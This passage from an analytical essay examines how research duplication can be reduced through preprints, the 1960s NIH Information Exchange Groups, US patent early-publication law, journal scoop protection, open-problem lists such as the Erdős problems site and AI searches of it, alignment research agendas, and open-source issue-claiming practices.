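A preprint gives other teams a stronger reason to avoid a question than a registry entry does. The team behind a registry entry may have given up, but a preprint contains a result, and readers can judge the methods. However, no reviewer has checked the preprint, and if its result is wrong, it can discourage people from working on a question that is still open.

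Authors commonly post a preprint on the day they submit the paper to a journal, and bioRxiv's links with journals let them do both at once. Readers have come to expect a more or less complete article. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* points out that this expectation delays sharing until late in the research process, and suggests that scientists could post single figures or short statements of a finding instead.

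### Two teams that start three months apart

Suppose one team starts work on a question and a second team, unaware of the first, starts on the same question three months later. Each team needs twelve months to produce a manuscript, and journals take another nine months to publish it.

| How the first team discloses its work | When the second team can find out | Months the second team has already spent | Months it can still save |
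|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article only | Month 21 | 12 (finished in month 15) | 0 |
| Preprint on completion | Month 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Announcement at the start | Month 0 | 0 | 12 |

The preprint saves the second team three months, the length of the first team's head start. The saving would be the same if each project took two years. A preprint posted on completion cannot save a rival more time than the gap between their starting dates, so it hardly helps teams that begin together. The second team could use its last three months to turn its paper into a follow-up, as some of the structural biologists did when they learned early that a rival had finished.

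Preprints are much more useful to teams that start later. Suppose other teams are equally likely to start at any point in the 21 months before the journal article appears, and each stops as soon as it can read the result. The average team wastes about 8.6 months if the first team waits for the journal, and about 3.4 months if it posts a preprint. This 60 percent reduction assumes that everyone finds the preprint on the day it appears and believes it.

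On these figures, the announcement would save the most work because every later team could skip its whole project, but only if those teams trusted that the first team would finish.

### The Information Exchange Groups

Biologists circulated preprints on a large scale thirty years before arXiv. Cobb (2017) describes in *The prehistory of biology preprints* how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the first Information Exchange Group in 1961. NIH administrator Errett Albritton had devised the scheme with two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler. A member sent a document to the NIH, which printed copies without reviewing or editing it and mailed one to every other member, free of charge.

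Each group covered a narrow field, and only scientists active in that field could join. *Informal Communication Among Scientists* (Heenan and Weeks, 1971) gives the fullest account of the rules. Members promised to treat every document, which the NIH called a memo, as a personal communication from a colleague and to give its author due credit if a question of priority arose. Albritton claimed that a paper was better protected if its author had circulated it in a group before publishing it.

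The first group had 32 members and worked on how cells extract energy from food. By early 1967 there were seven groups, with 3,663 members in 46 countries, and the NIH had sent out 2,561 different memos. Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, at first refused to join because he thought there was already "far too much careless and rapid communication" in his field. He later circulated one of his best-known ideas, the "wobble hypothesis" about how cells read the genetic code, through the group on nucleic acids.

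Green had hoped that members would send in half-formed ideas, objections and requests for help, but most sent finished manuscripts. Cobb estimates that about 80 percent of the memos were articles, and that a journal had already accepted around a third of those. The groups therefore had the same limitation as modern preprint servers, because most information reached members after the work was over.

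The volume of paper also became a problem. The nucleic acids group sent its members about fifteen memos a week. Across all the groups, members estimated that they read 39 percent of memos in full or in large part, and only the summary or title of most of the others. Printing delays at the NIH grew to as much as two months, about as long as the journal *Science* took.

Opposition from journals ended the experiment. In April 1966 the American Association of Immunologists, which published its own journal, voted 56 to 39 at a meeting against continuing to publish articles that members had already circulated through the immunology group. That September, editors representing 13 biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed to refuse any paper that had gone through the groups. Scientists needed journal articles for their careers, so few could risk sending in more manuscripts. In November the NIH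 announced that it would close the scheme.

The NIH expected the groups to cost more than $400,000 a year, which may have contributed to the decision. Publicly, it said the experiment had shown the idea could work but had outgrown the agency's facilities. Green blamed the editors, who he thought were afraid of losing prestige to a faster channel. The interferon group voted to continue without the NIH and was still circulating papers in the late 1970s.

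The NIH made a second attempt in 1999, when it proposed an online archive called e-Biomed, but the proposal collapsed within four months, again because publishers opposed it. The founders of bioRxiv avoided this conflict by reaching agreements with journals from the start. About two thirds of bioRxiv preprints and 73 percent of arXiv papers now have a matching journal article, so authors can use a preprint to establish priority without giving up formal publication.

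### What the members reported

ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes preprints in biology, still cites the survey of the groups' members as evidence that preprints prevent duplication. It writes that 466 participants reported 346 occasions on which circulated information had prevented needless duplication.

The original report suggests that ASAPbio's figure of 466 counts everyone who reported any kind of benefit. Only about half as many people reported avoiding duplication. The NIH sent a questionnaire to all members as the scheme was closing, and 1,077 of them, or 29 percent, returned a usable response. Of these, 483 answered the question about research decisions. Heenan and Weeks record that 456 people cited 1,021 instances in which a memo had helped with a decision, and that 235 people cited 342 in which one had "prevented unnecessary duplication". Heenan and Weeks were quoting a draft of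 the NIH's analysis, which may explain why the other numbers differ slightly.

A similar problem affects Cobb's statement that 94 percent of respondents said a memo had positively influenced a research decision. The figure matches 456 of the 483 people who answered that question. Those 456 were 42 percent of everyone who returned the questionnaire.

The question began by stating that the groups' purpose was to accelerate discovery, and asked whether members could document that this had happened. It asked them to identify up to four memos by number, describe what had happened, and tick the effects on a printed list, which included preventing duplication. Members received it at almost the same time as the letter announcing the closure, so those who wanted to save the groups had a reason to report benefits, while others may not have bothered to reply. But few people can remember the number of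 a memo they read three years earlier, so some real cases probably went unreported. The NIH thought the answers were obviously a substantial underestimate, but Heenan and Weeks disagreed that this was obvious.

An earlier survey shows how much the wording affected the result. In 1965 the co-chairman of the interferon group asked its members how the exchange had increased the rate of progress, if they thought it had. He did not ask for memo numbers. Of the 120 members who replied, 58 (48 percent) ticked the box for preventing unnecessary duplication. In the final survey, where members were asked for memo numbers, the share was 22 percent of those who returned the form and 6 percent of all members.

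A scientist's report of dropping an experiment because of a specific memo is good evidence that early circulation can work, since all four steps from information to a changed plan succeeded. But like other self-reported savings, these reports cannot show how much duplication the groups prevented overall. Some members would have heard the same news from a colleague or at a conference, and others may have been wrong about how similar their project was to the one in the memo.

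The estimates of money saved are weaker still. ASAPbio reports savings of about $10 million a year, which it converts to $29,090 per preprint in 2018 dollars. Only 251 people in the original survey estimated how much time or money a memo had saved them. The per-preprint figure also divides one year's savings by the number of papers from all six years.

### A law that published patent applications sooner

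The strongest causal evidence that early disclosure reduces duplication comes from patents. A patent gives an inventor temporary exclusive rights in return for publicly describing the invention. Until 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret unless and until it granted a patent. The American Inventors Protection Act changed this for applications filed on or after 29 November 2000. The office now publishes them 18 months after filing unless the applicant asks for secrecy and does not seek protection abroad.

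In 2000, applicants waited about three and a half years on average for a patent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) calculate in *Patent Publication and Innovation* that the law brought publication forward by about two years, although the 2023 journal version gives about a year and a half. Congress cited reducing duplicated research as a reason for the change. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose it, arguing that early disclosure would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

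*Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the law had the effect Congress wanted. It measured duplication by counting "blocked" applications. For example, one company might apply to patent a hinge in December 2000, and another company, unaware of this, might apply to patent much the same hinge in 2003. If the examiner rejects the second company's claims because the first company's patent shows that the hinge is not new, or that it would have been obvious, the study would count this as one blocking by the first patent. If the patent office had published the first application in June 2002, the second company might have designed something else.

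The measure has an advantage over most counts of duplicated research because a trained examiner has compared the two inventions and identified the earlier one. Lück and colleagues took US rejections from a database of 4.4 million letters that examiners sent to applicants between March 2008 and July 2017. They also used European Patent Office records, in which examiners mark a citation X if the earlier document alone defeats a claim and Y if it does so combined with others.

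### Three ways to isolate the effect of the law

Lück and colleagues used three research designs because simply comparing patents from before and after 2000 would mix the law's effect with the effects of other changes, including the end of the dot-com boom.

The first, a regression discontinuity design, compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. They took 17,382 patents that inventors had filed only in the United States, in the month before or the month after 29 November 2000. Patents filed a few weeks apart should be similar in most respects other than when the public could read them. The estimate is the sudden drop at the cutoff, after allowing for any gradual trend:

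$$\log(\text{blockings}_i+1)=\beta\cdot\text{after}_i+f(\text{days from cutoff}_i)+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here *after* equals 1 for patents filed on or after the cutoff and 0 for earlier ones, *f* models the trend, and β measures the drop.

In the second design they compared "twins", US and European applications for the same invention, which rules out differences in the quality or importance of the inventions. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the timing only for the US twin.

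The third is a difference-in-differences estimate. Lück and colleagues compared the change in blockings by patents filed only in the United States with the change in blockings by patents also filed abroad, which a foreign office would have published after 18 months anyway.

| Design | Fall in US blockings | Fall in European blockings |
|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | 9.9 to 13.3% | 5.4 to 10.2% |
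| Twins | No data | 7.2 to 7.3% |
| Difference-in-differences | 3.7 to 4.5% | 2.9 to 4.0% |

Lück and colleagues summarise the results as a fall of 2.9 to 14.3 percent, but the top figure appears to be a logarithmic coefficient. Their own conversion gives 13.3 percent.

Lück and colleagues also checked patents whose applicants had asked for secrecy. The law should not have affected these, and they found no significant change when they compared them with similar patents from before the law. A few firms tried to avoid the new rule. Nintendo filed 33 applications in the two-month period, 29 of them on the day before the rule took effect, but excluding that day did not change the results.

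### How much of the fall is less duplication

Another possible explanation is that examiners changed which document they cited. After the law, an invention had a published application as well as a granted patent, and an examiner who cited the application would not add to the patent's count. Blocking citations could then fall even if inventors duplicated as much work as before. Lück and colleagues therefore also measured blocking citations as a share of all the European citations each patent received, which should stay the same if examiners switched documents for every kind of citation. This share also fell, by 1.3 to 5.0 percentage points depending on the design.

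The difference-in-differences estimates should also cancel out a change of habit that affected both groups equally. They are the smallest of the three sets, at about 3 to 4.5 percent. Lück and colleagues consider them too low, since blockings also fell for the comparison group, perhaps because inventors pay more attention to US publications than to foreign ones. That explanation is plausible, but something other than early disclosure that affected all US patents could also explain the fall. The smaller figures are therefore safer to rely on.

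The US records are also limited because they begin in March 2008, when most patents filed in late 2000 would already have been public under either rule. Many of the later applicants could have read patents from both sides of the cutoff. The European records run continuously from 1977 and include the years when the law most affected what inventors could see.

Blocked claims could also fall without an equal fall in duplicated research. A company might do the same work as before, find a rival's application when it prepares to file, and either write its claims around it or not apply. The law would then mostly have saved lawyers' and examiners' time. Lück and colleagues estimate this minimum benefit at about 490,000 fewer rejection letters in the United States over nine years, each saving at least ten hours of professional time. If companies instead moved 5 or 10 percent of their research spending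 to new questions, the gain would be billions of dollars a year, though Lück and colleagues expect the true gain to be smaller.

Hegde and colleagues studied 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 that had European twins, and measured how much patents overlapped in technology. After the law, overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between patents that were related but less similar. This is what one would expect if close competitors used the new information to move away from each other while inventors in neighbouring fields used it to borrow ideas. Later patents cited the US twins 14.7 percent more often than before, relative to the European ones, and did so sooner.

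Hegde and colleagues found no sign that disclosure reduced the total by discouraging invention, as the Nobel laureates had feared. Firms whose publications the law brought forward by about 16 months more than average increased their research spending by 4 percent.

Some of the reduced overlap may come from narrower patents. In an earlier version of the study, *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (2018), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu found that patents filed after the law had nearly 5 percent fewer claims and more words in each claim, which usually means that a claim covers less. A narrower patent overlaps with fewer others even if the research behind it is the same. This is less of a problem for the discontinuity results, because Lück and colleagues found that patents' observable features stayed stable around the cutoff, and they matched patents on the number and length of their claims.

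### From patents to papers

The patent studies show that people change what they do when they can see others' work sooner. The effect may be larger or smaller for scientific papers.

A company that repeats a patented invention may get no rights at all and may have to pay the owner to use its own work. The second scientific team to reach a result usually still gets a paper, with a smaller share of the citations. Scientists therefore have less reason than companies to search for earlier work or to stop when they find it. Searching is also harder for them. Patent offices sort inventions into detailed technical classes and employ examiners to look for overlap, whereas readers mostly find preprints through keyword searches and social media.

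The patent disclosure law also applied to nearly all applicants, whereas scientists choose whether to post a preprint. Those who worry most about rivals tend to share least, so the most crowded questions may have the fewest preprints. Patent applicants who disclose early also have some legal protection, while scientists have only the custom of crediting whoever was first. A patent owner can claim royalties from anyone who used the published invention before the patent was granted.

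Preprints have an advantage over patent applications because they can appear as soon as the manuscript is ready, whereas patent applications remain secret for 18 months after an inventor has done enough work to file. In a field with short projects, another team could begin and finish the same work during those 18 months. This may account for some of the overlap that remained after the law.

ASAPbio cites the 1960s survey as evidence that preprints reduce duplicated research, but says that more data is needed, including a repeat of the survey with today's scientists. A repeat would be cheap but would have the same weaknesses as the original. The best evidence would be a direct test of whether preprints reduce duplication.

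Researchers could learn more by copying Lück and colleagues, who counted how often anyone's later work duplicated each patent, so that their count included the benefits to outsiders. Some funders, including the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, require their grantees to post preprints. A study could count near-copies of those grantees' papers before and after the rule began, and compare the change with that for similar scientists under no such rule. Papers, unlike patents, have no examiner to certify overlap, so the researchers would have to judge it themselves, as PROSPERO's staff did for reviews of COVID-19.

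### Journals that protect the second team

The publisher PLOS and the journal *eLife* still consider a paper if another team has recently published the same finding, a policy known as scoop protection. Researchers therefore have less reason to rush their work or keep it secret, but also less reason to stop if another team publishes first.

Lab Manager's *Reforming the 'Scoop' System That Hurts Science* describes a computer model that Leonid Tiokhin and colleagues used to study this trade-off. The simulated scientists choose questions, collect data, and either publish or abandon the work. Those who earn more rewards are more likely to advance in their careers, so over time the population adopts whatever habits the system rewards. When the penalty for being scooped was large, the scientists rushed out small, unreliable studies to be first. Scoop protection reduced this rush and gave them more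 time to collect data. But it also led some to keep working on a question after several teams had published results on it, so the community investigated fewer questions.

Protection did not end the rush in every version of the model. When new projects were easy to start and journals rewarded negative results well, scientists still did best by running many small studies. Tiokhin suggests making it slightly harder to begin, for instance by asking researchers to register their studies or have others criticise their plans before they collect data. Registration could improve research even if nobody used the register to look for duplicates, because the effort of registering would make researchers consider more carefully whether to start a study.

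These results come from a simulation, so journals cannot use them to predict how much extra duplication to expect. In structural biology, at least, a policy that reduced rushing could save money overall even if it made duplication somewhat more common. Hill and Stein's estimate of what other scientists spent on improving rushed structures was more than ten times their estimate for the surplus projects in late races. The two figures cover different periods, but the annual cost of rushing is still several times larger.

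The length of the protection relative to the length of a project determines whom it helps. If a journal protects papers for six months after a rival's publication and a project takes twelve months, only teams that had already started can benefit, and most of them would save little effort by stopping. If a project takes six weeks, the same rule also protects teams that start after the rival's result is published. Journals in fast-moving fields could avoid this by asking the second team for dated evidence, such as a preprint or a registration, that it had started before the first result appeared.

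## Public lists of open problems

An open-problem list describes problems that its author thinks are worth solving and believes nobody has solved. It can help a researcher who does not yet have a plan to register or a result to post. However, it does not show who is working on each problem, which is why the twenty researchers in the earlier example overlapped. It is also harder to keep accurate than a registry, because people who register a study know what they plan to do, but someone who calls a problem open is making a claim about the whole literature, which nobody has read in full.

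### Long lists and short lists

The length of a list affects how often its readers choose the same problem. The table below varies the number of equally good problems in the earlier example. As before, twenty researchers choose at random, and each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success.

| Problems on the list | Problems attempted | Solved, independent attempts | Solved, identical attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
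| 5 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 15.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 18.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

A longer list reduces overlap by spreading researchers across more problems, which helps most when they would all have used the same method. But the community can still end up worse off unless the added problems are nearly as good as the originals. Suppose the author adds eighty weaker problems to a list of twenty, and researchers still choose at random. If researchers on the same problem make independent attempts, the longer list does better only if each added problem is worth at least 87 percent as much as an original one. If their attempts are identical, the threshold falls to 63 percent.

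Ranking has the opposite effect. If the list of one hundred has a highlighted top five, and ten of the researchers choose only from those, the group attempts 13.6 problems instead of 18.2 and solves 5.2 instead of 5.8, roughly the same as with a list of only twenty. The crowding may still be worthwhile if the top five matter much more than the rest and the teams use different methods. A second attempt has to meet the 1.4 rule, and a third is justified only if the problem is worth about twice as much as an untouched one.

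### How the Erdős problems website works

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, sometimes with a cash prize for the first solution. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones had answers. In 2023 he began a list for his own use and put it online, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports that the site's database held 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved.

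Each entry on Erdős Problems states the problem, its status (open, proved, disproved or settled in another way), any prize, and known results with references. In a disclaimer on every open entry, the site's owner says that the status reflects their current belief and asks readers to search the literature before spending significant effort on the problem. Entries also have a field for people currently working on the problem. In December 2025, this field was empty for all seven entries on one page.

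Bloom decides which problems to include. He explains in the site's FAQ that he aims to include the interesting problems rather than every question Erdős ever asked, and that he rewrites statements he finds unclear. Readers report errors, missing references and new solutions by email or, since August 2025, in a comment under the problem. Bloom then updates the entry and credits them.

A public database linked to the site records when a problem's status last changed. In September 2025 a mathematician asked on a forum for the proof-checking software Lean whether users could also see when a problem's wording had changed. Bloom added a last-edited date the next day (Lean community, 2025). Someone who has spent weeks on a problem needs to know about such changes, because a correction to the wording can turn it into a different problem.

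Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of the solutions were new, but others were years old and had only just been rediscovered or checked.

### Ten problems with published solutions

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT a screenshot of problem 339, which the site listed as open, and ChatGPT found a paper containing the answer. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 the page for every open problem and told it to look online for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They describe the work in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 also filtered the responses, and the two mathematicians checked the references. They found published solutions to ten problems, noteworthy partial progress on ten others and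 a misprint in one statement.

Earlier searches had failed because of where and how the solutions were published. The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German. A 1984 paper settled problem 515 with a more general theorem but used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. Searching for the site's problem numbers could not find these papers either, since Bloom assigned the numbers long after the papers appeared.

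Mathematicians had wasted some effort as a result. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students before he found the solution in a 1976 paper. The paper's title was "On a problem of P. Erdős", which could describe hundreds of other papers.

OpenAI's first public statement about the search was accurate. On 12 October the researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone else had solved it twenty years earlier (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Sellke then shared the other results, describing the problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post (Fortune, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model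 solve famously difficult math problems*, 2025). Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution (Slashdot, *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025).

On any list, "open" means that the maintainer hasn't found a solution, but readers can easily take it to mean that nobody has solved the problem, as Weil did. The disclaimer on each entry explains the difference, but it didn't prevent this misunderstanding.

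### AI systems that repeated earlier solutions

Attention to the site grew quickly after October, and AI systems began to produce proofs as well as references. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem that no human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. Barreto asked users to put more effort into literature searches and wrote that he had now made this mistake twice.

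Between 2 and 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia had already identified the earlier solution to problem 333, but the team was holding back its results until it had checked them all. If it had posted each reference once confirmed, Barreto and Price might have skipped the problem.

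Aletheia returned 212 answers that its own checking system marked as potentially correct. Of the 200 that mathematicians could judge definitively, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one, which left 13 useful results. In five cases Aletheia had found a published solution, and in three it had worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. The other five were apparently new, though three solved only part of a problem.

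The hardest and longest step for the human experts was finding out whether a solution already existed. Their search reduced the number of apparently new results from as many as nine to five. Feng and colleagues suspect that even these five may have been known to someone who did not think them worth publishing.

The largest record of such work is a wiki that the mathematician Terence Tao started to track AI contributions to the site. It is no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, counted the wiki's entries.

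| Contribution recorded on the wiki | Problems |
|---|---|
| Mostly AI, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| Mostly AI, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| Mostly AI, building on earlier work known beforehand | 37 |
| Significant work by both humans and AI | 116 |
| AI search for earlier work | 77 |

The first two rows suggest that about three in ten of the AI contributions that looked new at first had a counterpart in the literature. Feng and colleagues' results are similar, with three rediscoveries and five apparently new solutions. The wiki's figure is a rough guide because its entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results, and a problem can appear in more than one row. The figure could also rise as people find more old papers.

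These rates are much higher than the share of open problems that turned out to have known answers. Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten of roughly 700, or about 1.4 percent. Selection probably explains the difference. Many of the problems that AI systems solved had short solutions by standard techniques, and someone may already have solved such a problem in passing. Problem 1089, for example, follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. A team that solves a listed problem easily therefore has a particular reason to search the literature again before announcing the result.

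AI systems have since solved harder problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same month, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. The resolved share of the list has risen from 35.5 to 47.2 percent since the first snapshot in Willems's data, but those figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

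### Whether the site spread people out

The website seems to have drawn some effort to neglected questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a paper Bloom co-wrote, notes that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved until the site popularised them. But the site also seems to have concentrated work on one man's problems by making them unusually convenient to attempt. AI companies realised that a single public collection could serve as a benchmark, so several groups ran their systems on the same few hundred questions.

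Those groups duplicated each other's work as well as older papers. Other people independently obtained five of Feng and colleagues' 13 results in the weeks between the team's first checks and its publication. One was a simple counterexample to problem 397, which another pair of AI systems also found. The problem later turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese mathematics competition. All these solvers could see from the list which problems to try, but not that others were working on the same ones at the time.

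*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a broader collection, gives another hint of concentration. It contains 12,151 records of research problems from 62 lists and separately documents 110 mathematics problems that remained open into 2026 and have since been solved. Erdős problems make up 5 percent of the records but 36 percent of the solved problems. Part of this gap arises because the search for solved problems included the Erdős site's own discussion threads.

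For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, Bloom also made a short list of the open problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. He included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI, he estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard. The short list will probably draw more solvers to fewer problems. That may be worthwhile because the problems on the full list vary so much in importance, especially if the solvers try different approaches.

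Some people have responded to the crowding by no longer working on the listed problems. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because AI now solves them. This reduces duplicated effort, but whether mathematics gains depends on what he works on instead.

Researchers should be able to measure these effects better, because Bloom added problems gradually, from a couple of hundred at launch to more than 1,200. They could count the papers on each problem before and after he added it, and compare the change with the change for problems he had not yet added. The comparison would be imperfect because he may have added the best-known problems first.

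### How far accuracy depends on the maintainer

The October search suggests that a list prevents duplication only as well as its maintainer knows the literature. Bloom is an expert in the field, yet at least ten of the problems he listed as open had published answers. Lists with less active maintainers are likely to do worse. In 2007 a user of another site, Open Problem Garden, asked that its listings show which problems were still open, and an administrator replied that a plan was about a week away (Open Problem Garden's *Should show whether a problem is open* (2007)). In the OpenFrontiers collection, 46 percent of records have no assessed status, mostly because the original lists give no current one. Another 51 percent are labeled "open", but the label only repeats the source's claim. While reviewing an earlier version of their benchmark, Yao and colleagues removed one problem because its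 answer was already in the literature and found that four supposedly open ones had been resolved in 2026.

But the accuracy of a list depends less on how much its author knows than on how much its readers know between them and how easily they can get it corrected. Bloom did not know about those ten papers, and his list became more accurate because readers could tell him about them and he made the corrections. A printed list would have kept its errors, even if its author had been better read.

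AI search has made those corrections faster to find. At the rate Sawhney and Sellke found, searching before a sixty-hour project would save about 52 minutes on average, which is slightly less than the hour a careful search by hand takes but far more than the few minutes of a person's time an AI search takes. Bloom, Tao and others now post unsuccessful AI searches under open problems. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely. Each one saves the next reader from repeating the search, although it becomes less reliable with time and cannot rule out a solution written in unfamiliar terms.

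Solvers who know the literature can still misread a problem. Most of Aletheia's technically correct but useless answers came from ambiguous terms, because Feng and colleagues had not given it the definitions on Bloom's site. In other cases the problem statement contained an error, either from the website or from Erdős's own papers. The team planned to propose better statements for these problems, which should keep later solvers from answering the wrong question. A list that recorded all published work would have shown that four of the five problems on which the team overlapped with other people already had solutions. It could not have prevented the overlap on the fifth, problem 652, because someone else found an answer before the team had published its own.

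### Lists and agendas in alignment research

Alignment researchers have written several lists, mostly less precise than Bloom's. The closest to his is Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he began posting in December 2022. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Nanda graded the problems by difficulty and wrote many of them for newcomers, with advice on how to begin. A linked spreadsheet let people add their names to problems. The list is now mainly of historical interest because the field's methods changed considerably from late 2023, when researchers took up sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a network's activity into more interpretable parts.

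Lee Sharkey and more than twenty co-authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025. It covers the field's methods, possible applications, and social and policy questions. Many of its problems, such as how best to divide a network into meaningful parts, could occupy several teams for years. Two teams could work on that problem without duplicating anything, so a reader who knew another team was working on it would still need to ask exactly what that team was doing.

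Anthropic's alignment researchers published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* the same month. It describes directions, such as how humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and gives examples of useful work in each. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute published agendas that divide alignment into narrower questions, including some for specialists in fields such as complexity theory and economics. It also based a grant programme on an agenda.

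| List or agenda | How specific the problems are | Status of each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Mostly small projects, graded by difficulty | Names and existing work in a separate spreadsheet |
| Sharkey and co-authors | Mostly broad questions | Not tracked |
| Anthropic | Research directions with examples | Not tracked |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mixed, sorted by topic or discipline | Not tracked |

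There appears to be no published data on which problems researchers took up from these lists, or on whether the lists changed how much their work overlapped. A list could plausibly reduce overlap or increase it. Nanda's list was long enough to spread people widely. If 200 problems were equally attractive, the twenty researchers in the example would attempt 19 of them. In practice, beginners probably favoured the easier ones. An agenda from a major employer or funder is more likely to concentrate work, because researchers who want a job or a grant have a reason to choose its topics.

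The status of alignment problems would also be harder to track than in mathematics. A correct proof settles a conjecture, but an experiment on one model may only partly answer a question about AI systems in general, and results from a newer model may reopen it. Labeling each problem "open" or "solved" would hide how complete or lasting an answer is. An alignment list would be more useful if each entry stated what result would count as an answer, linked to the closest existing work and gave the date when someone last searched for more. Its maintainers would still miss answers that companies have found and kept private.

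## Project boards and public claims on projects

A project board is a list of problems that also shows who is working on each one. For each claimed problem, it gives the name of a person or team, a status such as "in progress" or "finished", a date, and contact details. The names and statuses could have stopped the twenty researchers in the earlier example from choosing the same problems. The date helps a reader judge whether a claim still holds, and the contact details let them ask.

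Nanda's list of interpretability problems has a board of this kind. The post that introduced it, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, says the board is mainly meant to make the problems easier to browse, and also to help people avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. The board, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, has one column for finished work and another for people who are working on a problem but have produced nothing yet. People in the second column are asked to add a date, so that readers can tell whether someone "expressed interest yesterday or two years ago".

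### From posting to release

Open-source software projects have the most detailed rules for claims, because volunteers who have never met work on the same program. Most of the examples here come from GitHub, a website where such projects keep their code. Someone posts an issue, which describes a bug or a missing feature. A volunteer claims it by leaving a comment or by becoming its official assignee, then writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the project. A maintainer reviews the pull request, merges it if it is good enough, and closes the issue.

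Projects differ in who may claim an issue. Rust, a programming language, lets any contributor claim an unassigned issue through a bot. GitHub's *Assign issues to issue commenters* describes a feature that lets a maintainer assign an issue to one of several volunteers, who can decline by clicking "Unassign me". Palisadoes, an open-source organisation, has become stricter "because of recent AI abuse". It now generally assigns issues by hand only to people with more than 18 months of history on GitHub and a steady record of code updates. Posting a claim takes almost no effort, so people using AI agents could fill a board with claims on work that nobody intends to do.

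After someone claims an issue, the project has to find out whether they are still working on it. At Zulip, which makes chat software, a bot posts a question if a claimed issue has had no update for a week, and releases the claim if nobody answers within three days. OpenMRS's *Abandoned Issue Policy*, written for a medical records system, instead relies on people to ask for an update, which anyone may do after a week of silence. It also tells contributors that there is "no shame" in giving up an issue.

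Slow reviews can also delay a claimed project. Under Mattermost's *Inactive contributions*, a bot labels a contribution stale after ten days without activity. A coordinator then contacts whoever needs to act next, either the contributor or the reviewers. A bot that released claims whenever it found no new code would release the claims of people who had finished and were waiting for a review.

### Exclusive and non-exclusive claims

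When someone makes an exclusive claim on a task, other people are expected not to work on it. The maintainers of Material Motion, a set of animation tools, follow the rule "Assignment is ownership". They assume that assignees are actively working, and they remove those whose issues show no progress. Material Motion's *Working on issues* describes this as a way to avoid "cookie-licking", slang for reserving a task without doing it.

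With a non-exclusive claim, people let others know what they are working on, and others can decide whether to work on it too. *Assigning ownership of issues*, a guide from the website software project Drupal, recommends that in most cases contributors comment that they are working on an issue and specify which part. According to the guide, people easily forget to unassign themselves, and one issue often contains several tasks that different people could do.

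Exclusive claims are better at preventing overlap, but they keep out people with a different method. They rule out a second independent attempt even on a problem important enough to meet the 1.4 rule.

Non-exclusive claims are only useful if readers can judge how likely the claimant is to finish. Suppose that 40 percent of claimants give up at once without telling anyone, and the rest post their results within six months, with every date equally likely. On the first day, the chance that a claimant is working on the project is 60 percent. After three months, half of those working would have posted results, so the chance that a claimant who has posted nothing is still working is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43 percent. After five months without a result, it is 20 percent.

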